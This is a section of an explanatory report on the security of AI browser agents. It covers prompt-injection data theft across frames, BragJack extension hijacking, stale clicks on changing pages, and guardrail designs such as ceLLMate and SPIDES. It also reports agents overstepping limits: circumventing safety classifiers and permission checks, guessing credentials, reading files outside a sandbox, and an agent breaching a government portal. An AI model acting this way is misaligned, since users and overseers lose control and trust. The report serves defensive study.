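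| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, including passwords | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, except passwords | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, including passwords | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Only through chat memory | Yes, except passwords | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
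| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The researchers recorded a "yes" if an agent did something even once, and a "no" only after repeating a failed attempt at least three times in fresh chats. The "yes" entries are therefore more certain than the "no" entries. An agent that reads a frame in 30% of attempts would still fail four times in a row about 24% of the time.

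A "no" can also mean that the agent can't do something or that its model declines to. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in early experiments but never in the official ones, which suggests that the software's design didn't prevent it. A restriction that depends on the model declining might fail with a cleverer prompt or the next version of the model.

### What an injected page could obtain

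An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent can both read another site's content and pass it on. The first four configurations in the table could do both, but only Atlas in Agent Mode also followed the researchers' simple injection. When the user asked for a summary of a page, Atlas included text from another site's frame, and the attacker's page received it. The researchers also made the theft work in the opposite direction, with the embedded frame taking content from the page around it.

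Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow the instructions on the test page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try to develop sophisticated injections, because other researchers had already shown that these exist. They therefore have evidence only that, in these three products, nothing else would stop the theft if an injection succeeded.

The version with an embedded bank page is less realistic, because many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding their pages, and browsers often withhold the user's login from a frame. An advertisement embedded in a webmail page is more worrying, because the user is logged in to the surrounding page, which holds the valuable content. The same-origin policy stops the advertiser's code from reading the emails, but an agent that summarizes the page reads both the emails and the advertisement.

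The table provides less evidence that one open tab could steal data from another. Copilot was the only agent that freely read tabs from other sites, and it couldn't type into a page. Gemini and Claude could read such tabs only if the user included them in the request. Comet read other tabs from the same site but not from different ones, which matches the same-origin policy, but it didn't apply that restriction to frames.

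However, an agent that can open pages doesn't need access to the user's other tabs. If the browser is logged in to the user's bank, the agent can reach the account even when the bank's tab is closed. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security team at Brave, a competing browser maker. The user asked Comet to summarize a page, and hidden text on the page led Comet to fetch a one-time password from the user's email.

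Instructions injected into a page can also make the agent act on another site, for example by submitting a form there. Websites often defend against forged requests by putting a secret value in their forms that other sites can't read. An agent that fills in the real form sends the correct value, so this defence doesn't help. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had Claude follow instructions from an embedded frame and change the text of the page around it. Claude did this only after the user had explicitly confirmed it, so the test shows how far Claude's access extends but wasn't a successful attack.

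The researchers also identified a risk that requires no injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on past chats about other websites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, collected from several pages. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site with a false telephone number, the agent might later have given the user that number as the bank's. An agent may identify a phishing page while reading it but later be unable to trace information in its memory back to that page.

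### Design choices that reduced the risk

When the user clicks a button to summarize a page in Firefox AI Mode, Firefox writes a request containing the page's title and main text and shows it to the user. The text excludes embedded frames, so even a model that obeyed every injection would have no frame content to reveal. It would also have no way to act on a page.

Copilot appeared to work from similarly limited information, since it detected no frames on the test page. Like Firefox and Brave, it couldn't type into pages. These limits reduce the damage from an injection even if the model doesn't recognize it, so they are more dependable than a refusal.

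Claude in Chrome, at the other extreme, is an extension with access to every site. It was the only product that would run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside a frame from another site. The researchers consider this the most dangerous ability an agent can have, because code running in a page can do almost anything the site's own code can. Anthropic's developer tool leaves this ability off by default.

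Relying on screenshots doesn't restore the separation between sites, because a screenshot shows the model both a frame and the page around it in one picture. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude seemed to read frames from other sites only visually, since they missed text that the user would have had to scroll to see.

The safer products were also much less useful. Brave, Edge and Firefox couldn't fill in a text field, so they couldn't buy the kettle in the earlier example. They also ignored frames from the same site, which the same-origin policy would have let them read, so their summaries might omit part of the page. According to the University of Washington study, Firefox AI Mode was both the least risky product and the most limited.

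Developers may not have to give up as much. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest isolating agents by origin, recording where each piece of information came from and limiting how it moves between sites. The security company Trail of Bits also recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). But many tasks require moving information between sites, such as copying a flight time from an email into a calendar. Blocking every transfer would prevent these tasks, so developers need a way to tell which transfers the user wants.

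### How the companies responded

The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied constructively. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete, realistic prompt injection, and Perplexity declined it too. Anthropic and Firefox hadn't responded by the time of the university's announcement.

OpenAI's objection is accurate, since the researchers used a simplified injection. But OpenAI doubts that prompt injection can be fully solved, so it had good reason to examine what a successful injection could reach.

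In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In a later, milder FAQ, they advise caution in general and particular caution with Claude in Chrome, and they place Edge among the products with stronger security. Microsoft partly funded the research through gifts, but the test results support Edge's placement, and the paper also reports that Copilot reads other sites' tabs without requesting permission.

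No company appears to have announced a general fix. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), a June paper by another group, still found frequent violations. Its tests were harder than the simple attempts in February because they used software that automatically improves the injected text.

OpenAI has retired Atlas since the tests, but its ChatGPT extension now works in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. Belfiore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT peut désormais interagir avec vos onglets de Chrome, Edge, Opera* that since October the extension has been able to read the user's open tabs and, in its Work mode, fill in forms and send messages. It combines reading across tabs with acting on pages, which Atlas in Agent Mode did not do in the tests.

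Anthropic's newer safeguards make a successful injection against Claude in Chrome much less likely than in February, but they don't separate content from different sites once the model has read it. Before the study, Google had already announced limits on which sites Chrome's agent can reach during a task.

### BragJack: commands from a malicious extension

Browsers also keep a boundary between extensions and the browser itself. An extension may have permission to change web pages, as an ad blocker does, but it isn't supposed to control the browser's AI assistant. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the company Forever Security showed how to break this boundary in five products, in research called BragJack.

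The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the shared cause. Each assistant has a part inside the browser that can view pages and take actions, and a model on the company's servers that decides what to do. The part inside the browser accepts commands only from one trusted web page, the company's own. Extensions can change web pages, so a malicious one could interfere with the trusted page and send its own commands.

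| Product | What the extension could reach | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Gemini Live) | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots | Fixed in January 2026; $7,000 reward |
| Perplexity Comet | Local files, browsing history, screenshots, control of the agent | $7,000 reward |
| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | Fixed in July 2026; $5,000 reward |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | $900 reward |
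| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | $600 reward |

*Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the extension made an agent summarize the user's emails and send the summary to the attacker. Training a model to distrust web page text offers little protection here, because the command arrives through the channel that normally carries legitimate commands.

The attack works only if the user has already installed the malicious extension, and Forever Security didn't report any real attacks. An extension that can change pages on every site is dangerous even without an AI assistant, since it can read the bank's page directly. BragJack's most serious results are therefore in Chrome and Comet, where the extension also reached files on the computer. The official severity ratings are consistent with this, at 8.8 out of 10 for the Chrome flaw and 4.2 for the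 Edge flaw.

The Chrome flaw was the first of the five to become public, in March. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it reported the flaw to Google and helped with the fix. The results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account, although the rewards suggest the companies accepted the reports. Trent mentions patches only from Google and Microsoft.

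The security company LayerX had earlier found another way for extensions to control Claude in Chrome that would let an attacker take data from Gmail or Google Drive. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's fix was partial and that, according to LayerX, an attacker could get around it without the user's approval.

BragJack also suggests that the February results can become outdated quickly. Copilot couldn't act on pages in the University of Washington's tests, but Forever Security made Edge's agent act for an attacker. Either Microsoft had given the agent more abilities in the meantime, or the two teams tested different features.

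### Agents connected through CDP

Neither study tested a harness such as Browser Harness, in which the model itself sends CDP commands. Roesner and Kohlbrenner chose products that people use alongside their own browsing and left out agents built mainly for automation, such as Amazon's Nova Act. Weizman studied assistants built into browsers, plus one extension. Claude in Chrome comes closest because its "debugger" permission lets it send CDP commands, but its model works mostly through predefined functions.

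The results therefore don't automatically apply to direct control. BragJack depends on a trusted web page that passes commands to the assistant, but Browser Harness takes its commands from a program on the user's computer, so an attacker would need a different weakness. The University of Washington's table records what each company chose to show its model, whereas an agent that writes code largely chooses what to read.

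The underlying danger probably remains when such an agent uses its user's logged-in browser. The researchers expect automation agents to share many of the same weaknesses, because they too act with the user's authority. CDP also doesn't prevent the bank's data from reaching the forum. Finding out how often an injected page could exploit this would require testing each harness, model and browser profile.

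## Actions the user did not ask for: changed pages and overstepping agents

A browser agent can do harm even if nobody has tampered with it. In the kettle example, the user allowed a purchase only if the total was below $50. The agent could break that rule by misreading the page, perhaps by mistaking the price before delivery for the total. The page could also change after the agent reads it, so that a click meant for a $48 order confirms one for $56. Or the agent could read everything correctly, find that the only kettle in stock costs $56, and buy it anyway because that completes the task.

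Both cases leave the user with an unwanted charge, but the remedies differ. Reading pages more accurately doesn't help when the page changes after the model has read it. Checking the price again just before the click catches such a change, but it doesn't stop an agent that has already identified the price as too high and buys anyway.

### When the agent has the wrong picture of the page

Models sometimes act on information that was never on the page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, calls this hallucinating inputs. Mythos 5.1 does it less often than earlier Claude models and is also less likely to falsely claim that it has finished a task.

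The harness can also give false information to a model that reads pages correctly. On the night of November 16, 2026, a developer left Claude Code filling in forms and booking a call in the developer's own Chrome, using a custom browser tool the developer had written. *What broke when an AI agent drove real websites overnight* (tthanh2k6, 2026) describes a form on which the tool reported that it had filled in the date. The page's date picker had cleared the field as soon as the cursor left it, and the form was submitted without a date. As with a click that fails silently, the tool had reported its action rather than the result. It now rereads the field after typing and retypes the date once if it has changed.

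### The gap between observing and acting

Changes to the page are harder to guard against, because the agent read the page correctly when it looked. Jiang and colleagues treat them as a form of "time of check to time of use", an old problem in operating systems. For example, a program checks that a user may open the file with a certain name, then opens whatever file has that name. If an attacker makes the name point to another file between the two steps, the program opens a file the user has no right to see.

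Operating-system designers have two main defences against a file being swapped between the time a program checks it and the time it uses it. The program can keep the checked file open instead of looking it up again by name, or the system can combine the check and the use in one step that nothing can interrupt. A browser agent can imitate the first defence by clicking a particular element instead of a position on the screen. But browsers have no general way to let an outside program check a page and act on it in a single step.

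The researchers found a real example on the *Forbes* home page. The page loads normally, and the agent decides to click a link to continue reading. While the model is still computing, an advertisement slides over part of the link. The click lands on the advertisement and takes the agent to another site. A person would probably have noticed the advertisement and waited or closed it.

Not every change matters. Jiang and colleagues count a failure only if

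$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

Here *s*<sub>c</sub> is the state of the page when the agent checks it, and *s*<sub>u</sub> is its state when the action takes effect. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. A new advertisement at the bottom of the checkout page meets only the first condition, because "Confirm order" still does the same thing. If a banner pushes the button down and the agent's coordinates point to "Add insurance", the second condition holds too. It also holds if the button stays in place but the total rises from $48 to $56, since the click now confirms a different order.

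### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source agents in this study, published in March 2026, including the Browser Use library, sample programs from Anthropic and OpenAI, and WebVoyager. The researchers built nine pages that changed on a fixed schedule and added five live sites that change on their own. eBay and Amazon rotate the promotions on their home pages, Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap update prices every few seconds, and several people can edit a Google Sheets document at once.

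The agents typically needed 5 to 15 seconds for one step of reasoning, which left ample time for a page to change:

| What changes | Example | Seven agents that click at coordinates | Three agents that click elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons and layout (5 cases) | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | Failed every case | Avoided the error in every case |
| Prices, stock and other data (7 cases) | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | Failed every case | Failed every case |
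| Codes that expire (2 cases) | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | Failed every case | Failed every case |

The agents acted on outdated information in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case, or 89%. Only Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use handled layout changes. They still clicked their target if it moved, and usually got an error if it disappeared. Another agent, Midscene, read the page's structure as they did but clicked at coordinates, and it failed every case. So for layout changes, how an agent aims its clicks matters more than how it reads the page.

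The other failures happened even though the agents clicked the right element. In the ticket case, the agent read a price of $500 and decided to buy, but the price had risen to $700 by the time it clicked the correct button. The next page didn't show the new price, so the agent couldn't catch the change there.

The 89% comes from pages the researchers built or chose because they change, and the researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the gap, so it is not an error rate for everyday browsing. Some failures were minor. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, the agent only had to report a price, and an answer a few seconds old counted as a failure. An expired password does little harm unless the agent keeps retrying until the site locks the account. The ticket case and a similar auction case are more serious because they cost the user money.

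A dishonest shop could also deliberately raise its prices during the gap. Defences against prompt injection probably wouldn't detect this, because the page would contain no instructions and many honest sites change their prices too.

### Checking the page again just before the click

Telling the model to be careful doesn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page updates to the standing instructions of OpenAI's sample agent. The warning didn't give the model a newer view of the page, and the agent's results didn't measurably improve.

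A check in the harness worked much better. When the agent observes the page, the harness switches on two monitors built into every modern browser. One records changes to the DOM, such as new elements, altered text or a disabled button, but ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. Both run while the model plans. Just before the action, the harness checks the records. If they contain any change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, it carries out the action.

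The researchers tested this check on the same OpenAI sample agent, which had failed all 14 cases without it. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. With the check, the agent failed none of the cases, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. For a model that plans for 10 seconds, this is about 77 times shorter than before. It is also hard to exploit, because a malicious page doesn't know exactly when the model will finish. Suppose that planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every duration in that range equally likely, and that the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds. A page that makes one change at the best possible moment then succeeds with probability

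$$\frac{w}{b-a} = \frac{0.13}{15-10} = 2.6\%$$

The researchers estimated the range of 10 to 15 seconds for their own setup. In practice, the attack succeeded even less often than the formula predicted, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 when it came at a random time. Real planning times are less regular than the formula assumes, which may explain the difference.

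The check takes little time, but it may interrupt the user often. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rotating advertisements and other harmless updates can set it off. They tested it only on pages where stopping was the right decision, so the perfect score doesn't measure how many good actions it would block. If a share price updates every few seconds and the model plans for ten, the check would cancel almost every action, and the agent might never manage to buy the share.

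The monitors can't read a frame from another company, because the same-origin policy applies to them too, so they could miss a changed amount in an embedded payment form. They also can't detect a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the page.

For a purchase, a narrower check would often be more useful. The harness could compare only the facts the decision depends on, such as the total and the seller's name, and ignore the advertisements. The researchers suggest that browsers accept an action together with a condition, such as "click this button if its label and the total are unchanged". The browser would test the condition and click in one step, which would close the remaining gap between the check and the click. They also propose letting an agent briefly freeze one part of a page. Browser makers would have to build either feature.

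After it acts, the agent can also have a model compare the new page with what the user wanted. This can catch errors that an earlier check misses, such as a wrong price that appears only on the receipt. But it requires another model call, the model may judge wrongly, and the check comes too late if the shop won't cancel a purchase.

### What speed and scripts do to the gap

A faster model leaves less time for the page to change. If relevant changes come at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the probability that at least one falls within a gap of *g* seconds is

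$$1 - e^{-\lambda g}$$

If a page has one relevant change a minute on average, the chance that it changes between the agent's observation and its click is about 15% for a gap of 10 seconds and 1.7% for a gap of one second. Decision models, which choose an action in about a second, should therefore make far fewer stale clicks than the agents in the study. Asking the user to approve an action makes stale clicks more likely, because the page may change while the user reads the request, so the harness should check the page again after the approval.

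Sending actions in a batch makes the later ones riskier. If the model plans for 10 seconds and then sends five actions that take half a second each, the fifth starts 12 seconds after the model last saw the page. The two extra seconds matter less than the missing observations. An agent that sent the actions one at a time would have received a new view of the page before each one.

Scripts can make the gap much shorter or much longer. A script that reads the total just before it clicks may do both within milliseconds. If the code runs inside the page and doesn't pause between reading and clicking, no other script on the page can change the total in between, because a browser runs a page's scripts one at a time. Developers who disable such code for security, as Anthropic does by default, lose this protection.

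In a long script, though, the gap can grow. Suppose an agent reads 30 suppliers' prices, chooses how much to buy from each, and then places all the orders with a loop. If each order takes three seconds, the last one relies on a price that is at least a minute and a half old. The script won't detect an increase unless the model programmed it to compare prices again.

Jiang and colleagues list scripts as one way agents act, but none of their ten agents worked that way. How often script-writing agents include the right check is therefore still an open question, and it matters for direct control. Speed also reduces the chance that a person watching the screen will stop a mistake. A user might interrupt an agent that thinks for ten seconds before it clicks "Confirm order", but is unlikely to interrupt one that takes less than a second.

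### When the agent goes beyond its instructions

Overstepping is harder to define than a stale click because users rarely list everything an agent may do. Someone who asks for a kettle presumably expects the agent to visit several shops, but not to open a credit account at one of them. The agent that wrote its own upload function went beyond the tools its developers had supplied, but the user wanted the upload. Measuring overstepping requires deciding what the user authorized, which Anthropic has done in several ways.

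Researchers can test for overstepping by forbidding a shortcut and counting how often the model takes it anyway. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports rates of "hacking" on tasks done through a graphical interface. In AI testing, hacking usually means getting credit for a task by a route its designers didn't intend. Even with prompts against it, the rates were 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6, and 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026.

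Another approach is to test whether a model tries to access things it isn't allowed to use. In tests for the September 2026 card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tried to access resources outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5. These tests weren't specific to browsers, but a logged-in browser gives an agent a similar opportunity to overstep because it provides access to accounts the task doesn't require.

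Rates are much lower in everyday use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. All of this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the aim was always to finish the user's task.

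A completion is a single model output, however, and a long browser task can require a hundred of them. At 100 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 1% of tasks. The true share is probably lower, because several oversteps may occur in the same task, but the monitoring may also have missed some. The 0.01% rate is far below the hacking rates, probably because most everyday requests give the model no reason to break a rule, whereas a test for hacking has to offer a shortcut. An agent that often encounters login pages, paywalls and blocked forms may overstep at a rate somewhere between the two.

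Newer models do better in these tests, but not in every respect. In Anthropic's automated audit, where AI models examine another model's behaviour across many scenarios, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than any earlier released model. But it was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to get around a requirement for human approval, and it more readily accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. The second weakness could matter on the web, where a page can easily include a claim that the user has already agreed to something.

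Anthropic says the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, which are the ones people are least likely to supervise. Its internal tests also missed a real case in which Fable 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. An outside partner discovered this, then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Separately, recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain about the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, so it raised its estimate from "very low" to "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for the newest model.

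### How training can reward overstepping

The September card also describes how a model can learn this behaviour. Companies train agents in practice environments, where a program checks whether the agent has completed a task and rewards it if so. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials. In such an environment, an agent might reach a login page without a password, try a few likely ones and get in. If the program checks only the final result, the agent receives the full reward, and training makes it more likely to guess next time.

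The model then showed related behaviour in environments it hadn't trained on, so it had learned something more general than how to pass a few faulty tests. Anthropic reviewed all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training, which will help later models more than this one. On a real website, guessing passwords could lock the user out of an account or give the agent access to someone else's.

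Clearer rules may not be enough to stop an agent that oversteps. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. A clearer rule would give such a model no new information. The hacking rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also support this concern, since both models took shortcuts despite prompts against doing so.

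In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the setting as internal training and evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting interface. Sending instructions this way doesn't require a browser, so the breach is stronger evidence about overstepping in general than about browser agents.

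## Limits enforced outside the model: Chrome, ceLLMate and SPIDES

Training only makes a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but a limit in the browser or the harness still holds if the model does follow them. In the kettle example, ordinary code could block any order above $50, whether the model had misread the total, followed a hidden instruction or decided to overspend.

Researchers call training and attack detection "probabilistic" defences and fixed rules "deterministic" ones. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past a combination of two probabilistic defences every time, and past 12 others with similar ease. Fixed rules avoid this problem, but they need reliable information about what an action will do, what the user asked for, or who wrote the text that led to it. Browsers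 don't supply most of this information, so each design has to get it from another source.

An example shows how the designs differ. A user asks an agent to accept tomorrow's meeting invitations unless they clash with other appointments. One invitation comes from a stranger, who has used its description to request that the user's latest email from the bank be forwarded. The browser is logged in to the user's calendar and webmail, which are separate sites. Suppose the model would obey the request if it read the description.

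### Chrome: a list of sites and a second model

Google published its design for agents in Chrome in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads pages and proposes actions. Other parts of the system decide which sites the model may use and whether each action serves the user's goal.

For each task, the design keeps one set of sites that the agent may read and another on which it may also click and type. When the planning model requests a new site, a gating function checks whether the site is relevant. This function receives no web content, so an attacker's text can't reach it directly. The browser also withholds from the agent any embedded frames that come from sites outside the two sets.

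The invitation task requires only the calendar. If the planning model follows the stranger's instructions and tries to open the webmail site, the gating function should block the attempt. But if the user had also asked the agent to email tomorrow's schedule to a colleague, the agent would have access to the webmail site, and this limit wouldn't stop the forwarding.

The User Alignment Critic, a separate model, would then have to catch it. The critic receives information about the proposed action but no unfiltered page content, and it can only approve or reject the action. Forwarding a bank email to a stranger doesn't match the user's request, so the critic should reject it.

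Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before the agent sends a message, makes a purchase or does something similarly important. It requires confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Chrome never gives the model the password.

The design is only partly deterministic because the browser can strictly enforce the list of sites, but a model decides which sites belong on it. That model can make mistakes even if an attacker can't easily cause them. Parker doesn't report an attack success rate, task completion rate or delay, so outsiders can't judge how well the parts work together.

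Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. When University of Washington researchers tested Chrome about two months after the announcement, its agent could still read frames from other sites. Chrome may not have started withholding frames yet, or the gating function may have classified the test frames as relevant.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) identifies a gap that would remain even if Chrome withheld every unrelated frame. Many sites let another company's script write content directly into their pages, and the browser treats that content as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, the browser misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way.

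### ceLLMate: judging requests instead of clicks

A harness can block a function called "forward email", but it often can't determine what a click will do. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this the semantic gap. In an early experiment, they stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but it got there by searching for the site and clicking a result.

ceLLMate therefore checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites. A click that changes something in the user's account normally produces such a request, and the request's address and type indicate what it does. On GitLab, for example, the same request adds an access key to the user's account whichever button triggers it.

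The site's owner publishes an "agent sitemap" that gives each security-relevant request a name, such as "PlaceOrder". The owner or another trusted party also writes rules that allow a named action, deny it or attach a condition. A language model selects the fewest rules that each task needs. The model sees only the user's words and the rule descriptions, so web pages can't influence it. The user confirms the selection, which stays fixed until the user changes it.

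For the kettle, a rule could allow "PlaceOrder" only if the total is at most $50. Meng and colleagues point out that two $49 orders would each satisfy this rule, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders. ceLLMate reads the total from the checkout page and slows the agent down so that the page has time to update, which addresses part of the stale-price problem.

In the invitation example, the user has to name the calendar site, because ceLLMate rejects tasks that don't specify where the agent should work. It then permits the agent to read the calendar and answer invitations. When the agent tries to open the user's webmail, ceLLMate blocks the request because the task's rules don't include that site.

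If the task also involved sending an email, the agent would have permission to send one, and ceLLMate wouldn't check whether the stranger's text had influenced that email. A narrower rule, such as one that treats forwarding as a separate action, might help, but the mail provider would have to define it.

ceLLMate thus guarantees that the browser won't send a request the rules forbid, even if an attacker fully controls the model. This holds only if the sitemap is complete and correct and no other browser extension interferes. It also assumes that the agent acts only within web pages, without access to local files, browser settings or developer tools. The prototype doesn't cover WebSockets, a separate channel that many sites use for live updates.

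To test the guarantee, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that attack GitLab as a fully compromised agent might, for example by deleting projects. The scripts had permission only to read and write issues (GitLab's bug reports and requests), and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. The test is small, and every attack required a forbidden action, so the result mainly shows that the software enforces its rules correctly.

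Three language models selected the right rules for 94–100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of website. On shopping tasks with conditions, they correctly set both the rules and the details, such as a spending limit, 81–97% of the time. Some errors gave the agent too much permission and others too little. In one case, a model allowed the agent to create a list but not to rename it, although the user had asked for it to be renamed.

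ceLLMate adds a modest delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it and 14.9–16.0 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent completes under these limits, so it is still unknown how much they reduce its usefulness.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

Another approach is to keep text written by strangers away from the model that acts. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces such text with labelled placeholders. To get information about the hidden text, the agent queries a "quarantined" model, which can read the text but can't act. The answer must be a number, a date, yes or no, or an item from a fixed list.

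In the example, the agent sees a placeholder where the invitation's details would be. It asks for the start time, gets a date and time back, finds no clash and clicks "Accept". The request to forward an email can't reach the agent because the answer has to be a date and time. But the stranger could still make the quarantined model return the wrong time, and the agent might then accept a meeting that clashes.

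On 100 tasks across ten test sites, agents with masking completed about as many tasks as undefended agents, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agents had less clutter to read. On GitLab, the agents couldn't answer questions such as which feature an issue requests, because the answer is free text. They could complete these tasks when the user could approve the text first.

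### SPIDES: tracking where information came from

Zverev and colleagues published SPIDES in October 2026. SPIDES goes further than the paper on content masking, which Zverev also co-wrote, by tracking how hidden information influences later actions. It works with agents that read accessibility snapshots.

The user keeps a list of websites whose owners they trust, and SPIDES assumes the user has accounts only on those sites. The owners mark parts of their pages with an integrity label, which shows whether they can vouch for the content, and a list of readers, which are the sites that may receive it. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

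The harness also keeps a label for the agent's context, which is everything the agent has read so far. The context starts as trusted and public. If a piece of content would make this label stricter, SPIDES replaces that content with a variable, such as "var_2". The agent can send the variable to a quarantined model and show the result to the user without reading it. It can also ask to see the content, but its context then permanently takes on the stricter label.

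Two conditions determine what the agent may do without approval. *P*<sub>T</sub> holds if both the context and the details of the proposed action contain only trusted information. *P*<sub>F</sub> concerns private information, and holds if

$$o \in R_{\text{arg}} \cap R_{\text{ctx}}$$

Here *o* is the site that would receive the data, *R*<sub>arg</sub> is the set of permitted readers of any hidden data in the action, and *R*<sub>ctx</sub> is the set of permitted readers of what the agent has already seen. Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site requires *P*<sub>T</sub>, because the user may be logged in there. Typing without submitting requires only one of the two conditions, as does any action on an untrusted site. In all other cases, SPIDES asks the user.

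In the invitation example, SPIDES hides both the description and the start time because the stranger wrote both. To check for a clash, the agent asks to see the start time, which makes its context untrusted. SPIDES then no longer needs to hide other untrusted text, so the agent may also read the request to forward the email.

If the agent obeys, SPIDES asks the user before the agent opens the webmail site, because *P*<sub>T</sub> no longer holds. SPIDES would ask again before the agent clicks "Send". *P*<sub>F</sub> alone might not stop the forwarding, because the email never leaves the webmail site and SPIDES can't distinguish between recipients who use the same site.

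But SPIDES also makes the user confirm before the agent clicks "Accept" on a harmless invitation, which masking alone wouldn't require. This protects the user against a false start time but interrupts ordinary work.

SPIDES can also allow useful transfers between sites. If the user asks the agent to copy an event from a trusted page into another site, and nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, the transfer needs no approval. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had left open how developers could distinguish such transfers from theft.

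### How well SPIDES works

SPIDES guarantees that untrusted information can't influence an action that uses the user's account unless the user approves. Private data can reach an unauthorized site only if the user approves or if nothing untrusted influenced the transfer. Both guarantees hold whichever model the agent uses, but they require correct labels, honest site owners and a user who rejects bad requests.

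The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked test websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which a model does whatever the attacker wants once it reads one of the attacker's instructions. No attack succeeded with any of the five models.

The SPIDES tests also included SOPGuard, from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, which asks for approval when data moves between sites. In its own paper, SOPGuard stopped every unapproved transfer between sites and added only 2–6% to running time. But 53–73% of the attacks in the SPIDES tests succeeded against it, because it doesn't check what happens within a site. In one attack, a private message made the agent copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile on the same social network. SOPGuard let this happen in all 25 runs, and SPIDES blocked it every time.

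Content masking stopped every attack that used instructions, but 43–63% of the attacks that used false data succeeded. It also completed fewer ordinary tasks than SPIDES:

| Model | No defence | SPIDES | Content masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |

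These percentages combine the paper's separate results for tasks that depend on hidden information and tasks that don't. SPIDES lowered the results of the two GPT models and Sonnet 5 by between 5 and 11 percentage points. It didn't lower the Opus models' results, partly because it hid passwords and phishing messages from the main model. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some undefended runs that contained such material.

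Masking did much worse on the SPIDES tasks than in its original paper, probably because these tasks more often required the agent to pass on text. When Zverev and colleagues allowed the quarantined model to return hidden text, masking completed more tasks with most models.

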